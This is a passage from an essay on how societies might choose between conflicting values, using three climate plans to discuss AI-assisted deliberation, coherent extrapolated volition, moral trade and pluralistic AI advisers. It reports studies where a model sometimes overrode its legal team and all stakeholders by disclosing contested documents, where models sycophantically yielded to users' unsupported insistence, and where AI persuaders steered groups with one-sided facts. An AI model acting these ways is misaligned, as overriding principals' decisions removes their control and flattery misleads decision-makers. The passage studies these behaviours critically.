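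These systems had instructions to persuade, while the Habermas Machine has a different task. But the result means that convergence alone is weak evidence that a group has reasoned its way to an answer. If an AI could have led the same people to Plan B as easily as to Plan C, their agreement on C reflects the AI's instructions more than the merits of the plans. Participants who used the Habermas Machine almost never reported unwelcome pressure to adopt a view, but people persuaded by a one-sided selection of facts may not feel pressured either.

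The content of the conversations matters too. The AI persuaders' advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited an AI to messages as short and slow as a human's, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A good adviser also supplies information, and someone who changes her mind because of relevant, accurate facts has learned something. But an AI can give her thirty true facts in favour of Plan C and none against it, faster than she could look for the facts it left out.

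An experiment could help distinguish the two kinds of agreement. Researchers could give similar groups the same question but different mediators, some secretly slanted toward one answer. If the groups' conclusions followed the slant, the mediators would be inducing the agreement. Researchers could also let each group hear the best opposing case afterwards, and ask the question again a few months later.

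Tessler and colleagues made a weaker check in the 2024 study and found no significant link between how far the machine's statements leaned to one side and how far groups moved that way. But the estimate was in that direction and the assembly was small, so a modest effect remains possible. Nobody had deliberately slanted that machine, and an operator who wanted a particular answer would have far better tools today.

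### Agreement across moral traditions

None of the experiments described so far has shown agreement across deeply different moral traditions. The Habermas Machine's participants all lived in Britain. They surely included people of different religions and outlooks, but the study didn't group them by moral tradition, and they discussed policies for a country whose institutions they shared. Waves and the Taiwanese consultation also concerned local or national policy, and Collective Constitutional AI recruited only Americans. Habermolt is open to anyone, but agreement among its agents doesn't mean that their users agree.

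The most relevant exception comes from a much harsher dispute. Between April and July 2024, Andrew Konya and colleagues used LLMs and online group dialogues to help about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders write joint statements, including demands to world leaders. Each statement won the support of at least 84% of the participants on each side. This is impressive evidence that AI-assisted discussion can work across a national and religious divide during a war. But all the participants already worked for peace, a goal that many people on both sides did not share. And although they agreed on these statements, they may not have ranked their ultimate values in the same way.

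They may not have needed to. A community that regards a forest as sacred and a government that values it for storing carbon could both agree to protect it, for reasons that neither would accept from the other. Discussion is good at finding such overlaps, which a survey of people's reasons might miss. Agreement is harder when protecting the forest keeps another community poor. Global citizens' assemblies have brought people from many countries into one discussion, but testing whether discussion can settle such conflicts would also require recruiting people because their moral traditions differ, giving them a choice in which each option sacrifices something that one of those traditions values deeply, and letting them refuse to agree. Some groups might settle on a plan. Others might agree only that each community should live by its own answer wherever the decision allows it.

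## Must humanity choose one future?

Writers on the long-term future have proposed four main ways to choose between possible futures when people's values differ. An AI could work out what everyone would want after ideal reflection, people could postpone the choice until they had done that reflection themselves, they could bargain, or they could live apart and pursue different futures. Most of these writers are thinking of the far future and AI much more capable than today's. The three climate plans still test their proposals well, because somebody will have to choose a plan long before anyone has finished reflecting.

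### What people would want if they knew more

The most ambitious proposal comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, wrongly believing that the diamond is in it. Someone who hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't give him what he wanted. Yudkowsky would have a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, correct all of humanity's wishes in a similar way:

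1. The AI models the mind of each living person.
2. It predicts what each would want if she knew more, thought faster, were more the person she wishes she were, and had grown up further together with everyone else.
3. It gives less weight to wishes that are unpredictable, that contradict one another, or that are so remote from the person's present outlook that she couldn't understand them.
4. It looks for agreement, allowing for how strongly people feel. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.
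5. It acts where wishes agree, and needs less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity toward one particular future.
6. Where wishes diverge, it leaves the options open. If it can't make sense of humanity's wishes at all, it calls a programmer or shuts down safely.

Yudkowsky decided before finishing the essay that some of these rules should be optional, because they might make it too hard to replace a bad initial design.

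The best argument for the proposal is that it protects the future from its designers' mistakes. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, ancient Greeks who programmed their values into a superintelligence would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to terrorists who were building such a machine and wanted to avoid a disaster. They would never agree to leave out their religion, but they might agree to ask what everyone would want if they knew more and thought more. He concludes that he should follow the same advice.

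For the same reason, he refuses to write a list of rights into the design, since he expects he would get some wrong. He admits that a selfish 80% of humanity might then vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. The only safeguard he allows is the power to switch the machine off before it takes over, perhaps held by a "Last Judge" who reviews the predicted outcome and approves or rejects it.

If value pluralism is true, the difficulty begins where people's wishes diverge. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want an AI to save them from being killed, but people would still prefer different pizza toppings. So the AI should protect their lives and let them choose their own toppings. This works because people can eat different pizzas. But if their corrected wishes diverged over the climate plans, an AI that didn't intervene would let emissions continue, much as in Plan B but without the spending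 on adaptation.

Arbital considers a case where people have to share. If two people want different juices and you can carry only one, you look for a juice they both like, and if there isn't one, you might toss a coin. A coin toss is a sensible way to help, but it isn't based on what people would all want.

### Would reflection bring agreement?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined this question in its essay series "Better Futures". One of the essays, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. On that assumption, people could be expected to reach such a future together only if they agreed on nearly everything that matters and wanted to act on it.

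People with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and autonomy, and many of their disputes are about facts rather than values, which gives some hope of agreement. Forethought replies that these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so people may stop agreeing once they have plenty of them and must decide what to use them for. One person might then design a life of pure bliss and another a life in which she achieves her aims.

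People have also done little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who set out from the same place in different directions are still close together after 10 metres, but they may be far apart after 100 miles. AI could let each person reflect for the equivalent of millions of years, which would remove factual mistakes but might also move people's moral views further apart.

The spread of liberal values over recent centuries is weak evidence too. That spread may have depended on who won certain wars, or on what made industrial economies succeed. Some moral progress happened because mistreated people protested, which chickens in factory farms can't do.

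Forethought's main argument is a dilemma. If moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, reflection might reveal them. But those facts could seem so alien that people would refuse to act on them, or would prefer not to learn them. If there are no such facts, nothing guarantees that people who start from different intuitions and revise them in different ways will reach the same views. Even two people who both concluded that only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences are most pleasant and what kinds of mind should have them.

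The second half of the dilemma is more convincing than the first. Nobody knows what moral facts would be like if they existed, so the claim that they would seem alien is a guess. The comparison to walkers also depends on them wandering partly at random. If good reasons led them toward the same place, walking longer would bring them closer together.

Under pluralism, people could converge in their beliefs without converging on a plan. If Plans A and B are on a par, two people could reflect perfectly, agree that neither is better, and still choose differently. But pluralism also makes the target look less narrow. If several very different futures are excellent and none is best, people can end up in a good one without agreeing on which is best. They mainly need to rule out the bad ones, which is probably easier. The series contains little about bad futures, as *Better Futures discussion thread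 with Fin Moorhouse* acknowledges.

### Reflecting before choosing

If an AI can't be trusted to predict the result of reflection, people could reflect first. *What is existential security* describes a three-phase strategy that the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first make the risk of its own destruction low and keep it low, then work out which future would be best during a "Long Reflection", and only then start to pursue that future. The philosopher William MacAskill has defended the same idea. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute suggests in its research agenda, which MichaelA (2020) reproduces in *Quotes about the long reflection*, that reflection might need to come before irreversible decisions such as whether to spread to other stars.

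Waiting to decide can be worthwhile. Suppose a dam would permanently flood a valley. Building it is worth 5 if the valley matters little and −10 if it matters a lot, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Building now is worth −2.5 on average, and never building is worth 0. If people lose 1 in value by waiting until they know how much the valley matters, but then build only if it matters little, waiting is worth 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 on average.

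Waiting is the best choice here because people learn something and lose little by the delay. If the loss from waiting were greater than 2.5, they would do better to give up the dam at once. If they already know all the facts but can't rank the valley against the electricity, and further thought wouldn't help, they lose by waiting and learn nothing. Pluralists can accept that further thought sometimes helps, but they have less reason to expect it to produce a ranking.

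The proposed delays range from centuries to millions of years in a passage that Robin Hanson (2021) quotes in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that holding back physical progress for so long could damage people's ability to reason and to improve their morals. This claim is hard to test, but many moral questions arose from practical changes, so a society that changed little might have less to learn from.

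Another objection, reported in *Long reflection*, is that humanity can't reach safety without making some of the decisions it meant to postpone. To lower the risk of catastrophe permanently, it would probably have to decide how to govern the world and whether to enhance human minds, and some of those choices would be irreversible.

Every way of postponing the choice also favours some of the conflicting values over others. If governments froze emissions while everyone reflected on the climate plans, they would in effect adopt much of Plan A, and poor countries would grow more slowly. If they let emissions rise, ecosystems would suffer. Somebody would also have to stop impatient governments from acting on their own, which would reduce freedom from a global authority.

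MacAskill's more recent proposal is less demanding. His *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) describes an intermediate state from which society could still reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still see that a good education would help. A society might likewise want material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and many options still open. The long reflection is one version of this state, but there could be others.

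Aiming for a waystation suits pluralism better than searching for the perfect society, because people can want the same waystation for different reasons. But their values can conflict there too. Plan B would bring abundance sooner but lose species that Plan A would save, so a society would have to decide how much abundance to give up to keep an option open. MacAskill calls his list provisional and does not rank its items.

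Openness isn't neutral either. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (Crooked Timber, 2023) quotes a passage in which MacAskill prefers open-minded, exploratory values if some values are going to be locked in anyway. It objects that he pays too little attention to conscience. A believer who thinks her faith has settled how to live may think that a society organised around exploration has already rejected her view.

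### Bargaining between values

People who expect to go on disagreeing can still make deals. The moral parliament, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed with Ord, applies this idea to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. If she is 50% confident in a theory that puts ecosystems first, 30% in one that puts reducing poverty first and 20% in one that puts freedom first, the theories get 50, 30 and 20 of the 100 delegates.

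The delegates then bargain over many decisions at once. The 20 delegates for freedom could support the others on forests and clinics in return for a ban on any single government controlling the climate. A theory's delegates can therefore prevail on the issue that matters most to them even if they are few, and nobody needs a common unit for ecosystems, poverty and freedom.

The result depends on what would happen if the talks failed. In Bostrom's original version, according to Arbital, a lottery would then give one delegate complete power. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this rewards delegates who want to do harm. Suppose 1% of them would create a hell worth −100 to each of the others, while the best future is worth +1 to them. The lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to each of the other 99%, so the harmful 1% could demand almost everything in return for a deal. Yudkowsky accepts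 the objection and now rejects the lottery as a starting point.

The parliament also addresses a different problem from the one pluralism raises. An official who is unsure which of three theories is true can give each a share of the delegates. But an official who is certain of pluralism believes that all three values are real, so she would give every seat to that one theory, and its delegates still wouldn't know which plan to choose. She could give seats to the values instead, but to divide the seats she would need to know how important each value is, which is what she couldn't work out.

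Ord described moral trade between people in a 2015 article. In one of his examples, a meat-eater who cares about global poverty becomes a vegetarian in return for a vegetarian giving money to fight poverty, and both think the deal makes the world better.

The same can happen between a group that cares most about ecosystems and one that cares most about poverty. Suppose the ecosystems group has a fund to spend and the poverty group owns a forest. Each group scores the options on its own scale.

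| Decision | Option | Score for the ecosystems group | Score for the poverty group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the fund | restore a wetland | 3 | 0 |
| Use of the fund | build clinics | 1 | 8 |
| Use of the forest | clear it for farms | 0 | 4 |
| Use of the forest | keep it | 9 | 1 |

Without a deal, the ecosystems group restores the wetland and the poverty group clears the forest, so their totals are 3 and 4. If they agree to build the clinics and keep the forest, their totals rise to 10 and 9. Both groups would still gain if we multiplied all the poverty group's scores by a hundred, so nobody has to compare one group's scores with the other's.

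The deal also avoids ranking the two values, since it produces more poverty relief and more intact nature than there would be without it. This makes trade attractive to pluralists, but it requires a package that does better on both values. The climate plans include no such package, because switching from any plan to another does worse on at least one value. The parties would have to add something else, such as payments from rich supporters of Plan A to poor countries for the growth those countries gave up.

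Each side must trust that the other will keep its promise and would have acted differently without the deal. Suppose farms were really worth 0 to the poverty group, so that it would have kept the forest anyway. The ecosystems group would then have had a total of 12 without a deal. If the ecosystems group gives in to the poverty group's threat to clear the forest, its total falls to 10.

Forethought takes threats like this very seriously. If bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value of the future. It is still more hopeful about trade than about agreement, because a small minority could get much of what it values wherever others care little about it. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Partly because of these arguments, he now says 5% to 10%. These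 figures are guesses, and they depend on the assumption that futures can be placed on a single scale, which many pluralists deny.

Some conflicts leave little room for trade. In Forethought's example, two people who both value worship but serve different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. A community that regards its forest as sacred may refuse to trade it at all. People with no land or money have little to bargain with, however much the outcome matters to them.

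### Living by different answers

Forethought imagines a deal in which people with common-sense values keep the Milky Way while utilitarians, who want to create as much well-being as possible, take all the other galaxies. Each side gets nearly everything it wants because neither has to share its territory with the other.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed something similar on Earth. He doubted that any one society would be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Picasso. So his utopia is a framework in which people may found any kind of community and try to attract members, but may not force anyone to join or stay. A community could ban private business or require daily prayer. A central authority would protect people from violence and uphold their right to leave.

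Nozick's framework suits pluralism well. If several ways of life are good and none combines all their advantages, a world with many communities can contain more kinds of value than any single society. People can also learn from one another's experiments. But the right to leave is of little use to someone with no money and nowhere to go, and children don't choose where they grow up. Nozick recognised these limits, and he also recognised that real communities affect one another in ways his ideal model leaves out.

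Polycentric government, in which many authorities at different levels make rules, is meant to handle those effects. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared fisheries and irrigation systems for generations without a central manager or private ownership. In a 2009 paper on climate change, she argued that cities, regions and countries shouldn't wait for a single global treaty. Cutting emissions often makes local air cleaner, and others can copy local schemes that succeed. She did not think local action would be enough, because a factory can move to a place with weaker rules, and those who do nothing still benefit from other people's cuts.

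Joel Leibo and colleagues applied similar ideas to AI in a 2025 paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They reject what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that rational people would agree on one ethics if they talked long enough under ideal conditions. They ask for workable norms instead of shared values. Neighbours can agree to keep quiet after ten without agreeing on what makes a good life, and an AI system could follow different norms in different communities. Leibo and colleagues want to let communities adapt these norms and to divide authority over the norms among many bodies.

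Pluralists have good reason to treat lasting disagreement as normal, and their approach works even if no amount of reflection would end that disagreement. Its weakness is that a norm can be workable and still unjust. Many caste systems kept order for centuries because the people at the bottom couldn't change them. A critic of such a norm needs a value that applies across communities, such as a limit on what one person may do to another. Pluralists can supply one, since they don't have to accept every practice a community defends. But an authority that enforced that value would be imposing at least one shared answer.

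### Which decisions have to be joint?

Separate communities still share one atmosphere. If one country adopts Plan C, its neighbours cannot opt out, because particles in the stratosphere spread around the world. A single country with enough aircraft could cool the whole planet, which economists call the free-driver problem. When one community's action determines the result for all of them, they have to decide jointly, or whoever acts first will decide for everyone.

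A second difference matters as much, namely how easily people can undo what they have done.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Each community can decide for itself | its working hours | demolishing its old town |
| All communities share the result | a brief trial of cooling the planet | the amount of carbon dioxide in the air |

Most big choices combine decisions that humanity has to make jointly with decisions that each country can make for itself. Countries have to agree on how much greenhouse gas to emit in total and how to divide that total between them, but how each keeps to its share is mostly its own affair. One can build nuclear plants and another can eat less meat, and they don't have to agree about whether forests are sacred or adopt a common way of life.

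People have to draw the line between joint and separate decisions by arguing about rights as well as by measuring physical effects. Someone who thinks that forests have ultimate value may care even about forests on the other side of the world that will never affect her, just as the prude in Sen's example cared about what the other man read. If every such concern made a decision joint, communities could decide almost nothing alone. But if none did, outsiders would have no say when a community tortured its own members.

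Reversibility also involves a value judgment. Governments could loosen Plan A's limits on emissions at any time, but a child who had gone without school because of slower growth wouldn't get those years back. Plan B would leave carbon dioxide in the air for centuries, and the species it destroyed would be gone for good. Plan C's particles would fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, but if greenhouse gases had built up in the meantime, stopping would bring back decades of suppressed warming within a few years. The plan would become harder to abandon the longer it ran.

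Irreversible joint decisions need the most caution and the widest consent, since nobody can opt out and later generations can't repair the damage. Yudkowsky suggests that stopping something should take less agreement than starting it, which makes sense only when stopping it leaves people with a tolerable alternative. For example, if a minority could block every climate plan, warming would continue.

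Governments could often start without committing to a complete plan. They could first make the emissions cuts that cost the poor least, pay poor countries for any growth they lost, and limit cooling to research until several governments had agreed on how to stop it. These steps would leave more choices open than adopting B or C outright. But they would still impose one pace of cuts and one scale of payments on people who disagree about both, so an institution would need the authority to set them.

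## What should an AI adviser on global decisions be built to do?

An institution that sets the pace of emissions cuts will probably ask AI systems for advice, and somebody has to decide what kind of answer those systems should give. Standard training moves a chatbot toward the answers that raters prefer on average. Pluralistic alignment instead means designing AI systems to serve people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposed three targets for such systems, and most later work uses its terms.

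### Three targets

An Overton-pluralistic system presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerable system answers faithfully from a chosen standpoint, such as that of a culture, a school of thought or a single value. A distributional system gives each answer as often as a particular population would, so if 30% of a country supports a tax, the system supports it in 30% of its replies.

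| Target | What the adviser would say about the climate plans | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Plan C does most for poverty, Plan A for ecosystems and Plan B for freedom from a global authority, and there are good reasons for each | which plan to adopt |
| Steerable | Plan A if told to put ecosystems first, Plan B for freedom, Plan C for poverty | which standpoint to use |
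| Distributional | each plan in a third of its replies, if it matches the three blocs whose rankings formed a cycle | which reply to act on |

None of these advisers makes the decision, and Sorensen and colleagues don't claim that any of them does. An official who consulted the distributional adviser three times could be told to adopt three different plans. Sorensen and colleagues recommend Overton pluralism for advice, steering for customisation, and matching a population for simulations of public opinion.

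Each target also depends on an earlier value judgment. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A popular falsehood could pass the second test, such as the belief that greenhouse gases don't warm the planet. To reduce the risk of false balance, they suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. This helps with factual claims, but not with choosing between values.

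Somebody has to decide which standpoints a steerable system can take, and a standpoint as broad as "African farmers" invites stereotypes. A distributional system requires somebody to choose the population it represents, and it will repeat that population's harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

### How well do current systems do?

The evidence on the Overton target suggests that models can present a wider range of answers than they usually do. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, simply asking for diverse values made traditional answers much more common. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to cover several perspectives by default.

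Researchers usually test the distributional target by comparing a model's answers with opinion surveys, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes. When Sorensen and colleagues did this in 2024, almost all the models they tested matched people's answers less well after alignment training. Those models are long out of date, but the 2026 research on simulated respondents still found that LLMs' answers varied too little.

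It matters how a steerable system reaches its answer. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared LLMs on organisational decisions and found that, in one domain, models with similarly accurate answers differed greatly in how well their reasoning followed the organisation's policy. An adviser told to put ecosystems first might likewise recommend Plan A only because most texts about ecosystems favour fast cuts. It would then keep recommending Plan A after new evidence showed that another plan saved more species.

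A more basic test is whether a model gives the same answer when only the wording changes. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine LLMs in charge of three simulated dilemmas. In one, a monitoring agent detects a chemical leak and must decide whether to act at once or follow its instructions and wait for legal review. The researchers wrote five versions of each dilemma with the same morally relevant facts and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of seriousness. Rewording alone changed a model's rate of action by up to 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the change exceeded 50 points in at least one dilemma.

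Libert and colleagues also altered the facts so that everyone affected, and everyone in authority, favoured the same option. In a dilemma about what to tell a customer of a financial service, GPT-5.4 chose that option almost every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it only about 72% of the time, and sometimes insisted on giving details from documents that the legal team had said contained errors.

Three dilemmas are a small sample, newer models may be steadier, and an adviser that writes a report has more room for caveats than an agent that must act or wait. But officials can easily run the same check on an adviser. If it recommends Plan A when the question mentions "cutting emissions" and Plan B when it mentions "limiting industry", they shouldn't rely on either recommendation.

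### Weighted sums and Pareto frontiers

An adviser could also calculate how the plans compare. Software for pursuing several goals at once does this in two main ways, illustrated below with invented scores from 0 to 10. The scores keep the rankings of Plans A, B and C. Plan D is Plan B without the spending on adaptation. Plan E combines slower cuts than Plan A with a little cooling controlled by several governments.

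| | Relief of poverty | Intact ecosystems | Freedom from a global authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Plan B | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Plan C | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Plan D | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Plan E | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The first method is a weighted sum:

total = w₁ × poverty + w₂ × ecosystems + w₃ × freedom

The three weights add up to 1. If they are equal, Plan A wins with 5.3, ahead of B and C with 5.0 each. If poverty gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, Plan C wins with 6.0. If poverty and ecosystems get equal weight, whoever sets the weight on freedom can make any of the three plans win, because Plan C comes first when freedom gets less than 27% of the total weight, Plan A between 27% and 40%, and Plan B above 40%.

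Engineers already set such weights for driverless cars. As Wang (2026) explains in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the car's software scores each possible path for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then takes the path with the best weighted total. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives reliably. Nobody claims that the result is a defensible judgment about how to divide risk between people.

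Weighted sums also can't reflect a preference for avoiding very low scores, because they treat a fall from 3 to 1 exactly like a fall from 9 to 7. A cautious government might want Plan E because it doesn't do very badly on anything, and a rule that compared only each plan's lowest score would choose it. But no set of weights can make Plan E win. Averaged across Plans A, B and C, the scores are 5.7, 5.0 and 4.7, all higher than Plan E's. Whatever the weights, at least one of those three plans must do at least as well as their average, and so better than Plan E.

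The second method finds the Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot be improved on one measure without loss on another. Plan D is not on the frontier because Plan B dominates it, being better on poverty and just as good on the other two values. This comparison doesn't require setting any weights. Plans A, B, C and E are all on the frontier, and the method doesn't choose between them.

Wang discusses a 2020 study of liver transplants in the United States in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used a frontier. An available liver could go to the sickest patient anywhere in the country or to someone closer. Sharing organs more widely reduces regional differences but means longer journeys, which can damage the organ. One possible rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. Once somebody has set the penalty, the rule produces a single ranking for every liver.

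Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of such rules on historical records and recorded for each the total deaths, regional differences in access, distances travelled and number of transplants that went to patients at each level of severity. The simulations let them identify the rules that others dominated without deciding how many deaths regional fairness was worth. They left the choice between the remaining rules to the people responsible for transplant policy.

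This is a good model for a global adviser, but its results depend on which measures are included. A plan can look dominated because nobody has measured what it does best. If the table included costs to taxpayers, Plan D might return to the frontier, since it spends nothing on adaptation. Adding measures usually leaves more options on the frontier, so an adviser that measured everything might rule out almost nothing.

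### Can a machine recognise a hard choice?

Ruth Chang, who argues that the options in a hard choice can be on a par, wants machines to recognise such choices and pass them to people. In a 2024 essay that Wang quotes, she writes that a machine facing one "should halt its processing and await human input". She draws on Bryce Goodman, who argued in 2021 that hard choices limit what decision-making AI can do.

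Wang agrees that current systems can't recognise hard choices, but makes four criticisms of Chang and Goodman:

- Chang doesn't say which kind of AI she means, and Goodman, who wrote before ChatGPT, covers only two kinds of machine learning.
- They don't explain why machines need this ability, although people have long let ordinary software decide without it.
- Chang defines hard choices by the reasons an agent has, while machines, in Wang's view, don't respond to reasons at all.
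- They offer no constructive proposal.

The last criticism is harsh, since asking for human input is a proposal. But the first is important, because a machine has to detect which choices are hard in order to stop at the right time.

Wang's own argument starts with the two optimisation methods. A weighted sum always makes one option better or both equal, so it leaves no room for a hard choice. A Pareto frontier leaves options unranked, but for different reasons. If one option prevents the Holocaust and the other provides a piece of cake, both can be on the frontier because each is better on one measure, even though nobody would hesitate to choose the first. The frontier can also include two baskets of fruit that a shopper likes equally, or the options in a hard choice. It doesn't show which of these cases the official faces. Looking for cases in which a model gives each option a 50% chance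 doesn't help either, because the model may lack information or rate the options as equal.

LLMs complicate the argument because they can say that a choice is hard and explain why. Wang replies that an LLM predicts what a person might say without weighing any objectives of its own. He also doubts that researchers could train one to recognise hard choices reliably, since few people labelling examples distinguish a hard choice from a tie or from uncertainty. However, his argument is about machines that make decisions, and he accepts that LLMs can be good advisers. An official can check an LLM's explanation of why Plans A and B are hard to compare, whether or not the LLM weighed any objectives.

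Wang also suggests how a decision-making machine might detect hard choices, though nobody has tested the idea. The machine would contain an ensemble, a group of models that all score the same options, each with a different but acceptable set of weights. If the same option scores highest in every model, the machine ranks it first. If the options tie in every model, the machine treats them as equal. If the models' results differ, it classifies the choice as hard.

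For the climate plans, the ensemble might contain three models that give freedom 20%, 30% and 45% of the weight and divide the rest equally between poverty and ecosystems. The first would choose Plan C, the second Plan A and the third Plan B. They would still disagree if Plan A's poverty score rose from 3 to 3.1, as the small-improvement argument requires. All three models would still prefer Plan B to Plan D.

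The ensemble gives the same results as Sen's partial rankings and has the same weakness, since somebody has to decide which weights are acceptable. The models' results would differ in the same way if there were one correct set of weights that the designers didn't know. So the ensemble can show that a decision depends on the weights, but the designers have to explain why they allowed more than one set.

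### Who should resolve it?

A machine that detects a hard choice could pass it to a person, pick at random or try to resolve it. Wang thinks human review is often not enough. A driverless car may face many hard choices in one journey, and handing each one to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and cause accidents. Random choice is quick and uses few resources, but it can seem inappropriate when the stakes are high.

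Wang defines resolving a hard choice as coming to prefer one option through deliberation. His example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother. If the student thinks it through and decides to fight, he changes his own priorities. Machines can adjust their objectives in limited ways, within frameworks that people have designed for their own purposes. A machine that resolved hard choices as the student does would need more freedom to change its objectives. Those objectives might then drift from ours, and the machine's decisions would be harder to explain. People might also want to make some choices between values themselves.

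Wang reaches no final verdict on granting machines this autonomy, but he sees some possible benefits, for instance if society wants to hold machines accountable for their choices. The case for it is much weaker for climate policy than for cars, because governments have months or years to decide. Chang's proposal therefore suits global decisions better than it suits many of the machines Wang discusses. The adviser only has to show officials where the hard choice is, and they can resolve it themselves.

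### Keeping the values open to revision

Even a good set of weights can become outdated. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that no fixed statement of values, whether a formula or a list of principles, is enough to keep an increasingly capable and independent AI system aligned. One reason is that records of what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. Another is that people's values conflict and have no common measure. The third is that AI changes the world in ways that alter what the original words mean. For example, designers might require an assistant to get a user's consent, and define consent as explicit approval. If the user later comes to trust the assistant so much that she approves whatever it suggests, the assistant will still satisfy the rule without protecting her independence.

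Spizzirri also points out that a Pareto frontier only postpones the problem of weighing values, since a system that acts has to pick one option from it. An adviser can leave that choice to people, but it still has to deal with changes in what the values mean. If AI systems came to run the cooling in Plan C, "freedom from a global authority" would have to cover dependence on machines as well as on governments.

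He argues against statements of values that cannot be revised, though he accepts that they may be adequate for limited tools under human supervision. An adviser that only writes reports is close to being such a tool. Revision is also risky, because whoever controls it can change the values to suit a decision already made. Constitutions are hard to amend partly for this reason. A sensible compromise would be to review an adviser's values at fixed intervals, publish every change, and prevent governments from altering them during a dispute.

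An adviser can also hide disagreement by agreeing with whoever is using it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that a system may express many views across all its users while telling each user what she already believes. A finance minister who favours Plan B and an environment minister who favours Plan A might then both come to a meeting convinced that the adviser supports them.

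To test this, the researchers wrote 198 short conversations in which a user makes a claim about a contested matter and then insists on it without offering a new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's position in 73% of them, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of a smaller set of 100. Raters judged that there was a good reason for only 18% of Claude's changes in position and 11% of GPT-4o's.

These figures probably make the models look somewhat worse than they were. A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so some of the changes may have been improvements, and the coders had to count unclear cases as giving in. Both models are now old, and Vishwarupe and colleagues call the study illustrative. Still, they sensibly recommend that a system admit the limits of any view it expresses, point out conflicts between values, and change its position only when it has a new reason. Two officials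 could test the last recommendation by pressing the same adviser in opposite directions.

Mushkani thinks people should be able to challenge an adviser's categories as well as its answers. He describes a project that trained a model to rate how inclusive streets were from photographs. Participants had linked inclusivity to acceptance, safety and belonging, but photographs mostly show what a street looks like, so the model could end up rating that instead. Residents who could only appeal their street's score would have had no way to challenge what the model counted as inclusive. Mushkani uses "outcome pluralism" for systems that offer a variety of answers, and "procedural pluralism" for systems that also give affected people a say over the categories, evidence and rules.

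The climate table has the same problem. A community that regards a forest as sacred might object to a column that counts it the same as any other forest of equal size. Families who live by gathering food there might object that "relief of poverty" covers only income, so the table could show them as better off under the plan even if they had lost their livelihood. More data would only fill in the existing columns, so these people need a way to get a column changed or added before the adviser compares the plans.

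Procedural pluralism takes time and money. Mushkani acknowledges that it can burden communities with unpaid work, so he wants participants to be paid. He has proposed a set of questions for auditing AI projects but has no evidence yet that using them leads to better decisions.

### The case for closing the discussion

Critics of this openness can point out that decisions have deadlines, and that emissions continue while governments discuss which categories to use. An adviser that responds to every question by adding more perspectives may make it seem responsible to delay.

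Long lists of options can also favour those who are already powerful. A large finance ministry can study 40 climate plans and hire consultants to propose 40 more, while a small island state may have three people to read them all. Each year of discussion benefits companies that profit from present policies and harms people whose homes are flooding. A right to reopen decisions has the same drawback if only the rich can afford to use it.

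Mushkani proposes "provisional consensus", in which people decide on time, give public reasons, record objections and agree on what would lead them to revise the decision. This meets the objection about deadlines, but protecting weaker parties requires more. The list of options should be short, every delegation should get help to understand it, and it should be easier for those who suffer the losses to reopen a decision than for those who merely dislike it.

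A third objection is that some views deserve no place in the range. An adviser shouldn't present the denial of well-established physics as one perspective among several, or suggest that deaths in poor countries matter less. Pluralists can accept this objection. Mushkani would exclude claims that deny other people equal standing, and he wants whoever decides what to exclude to state what they excluded, why, and how to appeal. Without such a record, a government could easily call its opponents' views unreasonable and remove them from the adviser's answers.

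### What a good report might say

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve this. A report on the climate plans should therefore show how the plans compare and who would bear each loss. The sample report below uses invented figures that match the scores above. One point for poverty represents 50 million people, and one point for ecosystems represents 10 million hectares of forest.

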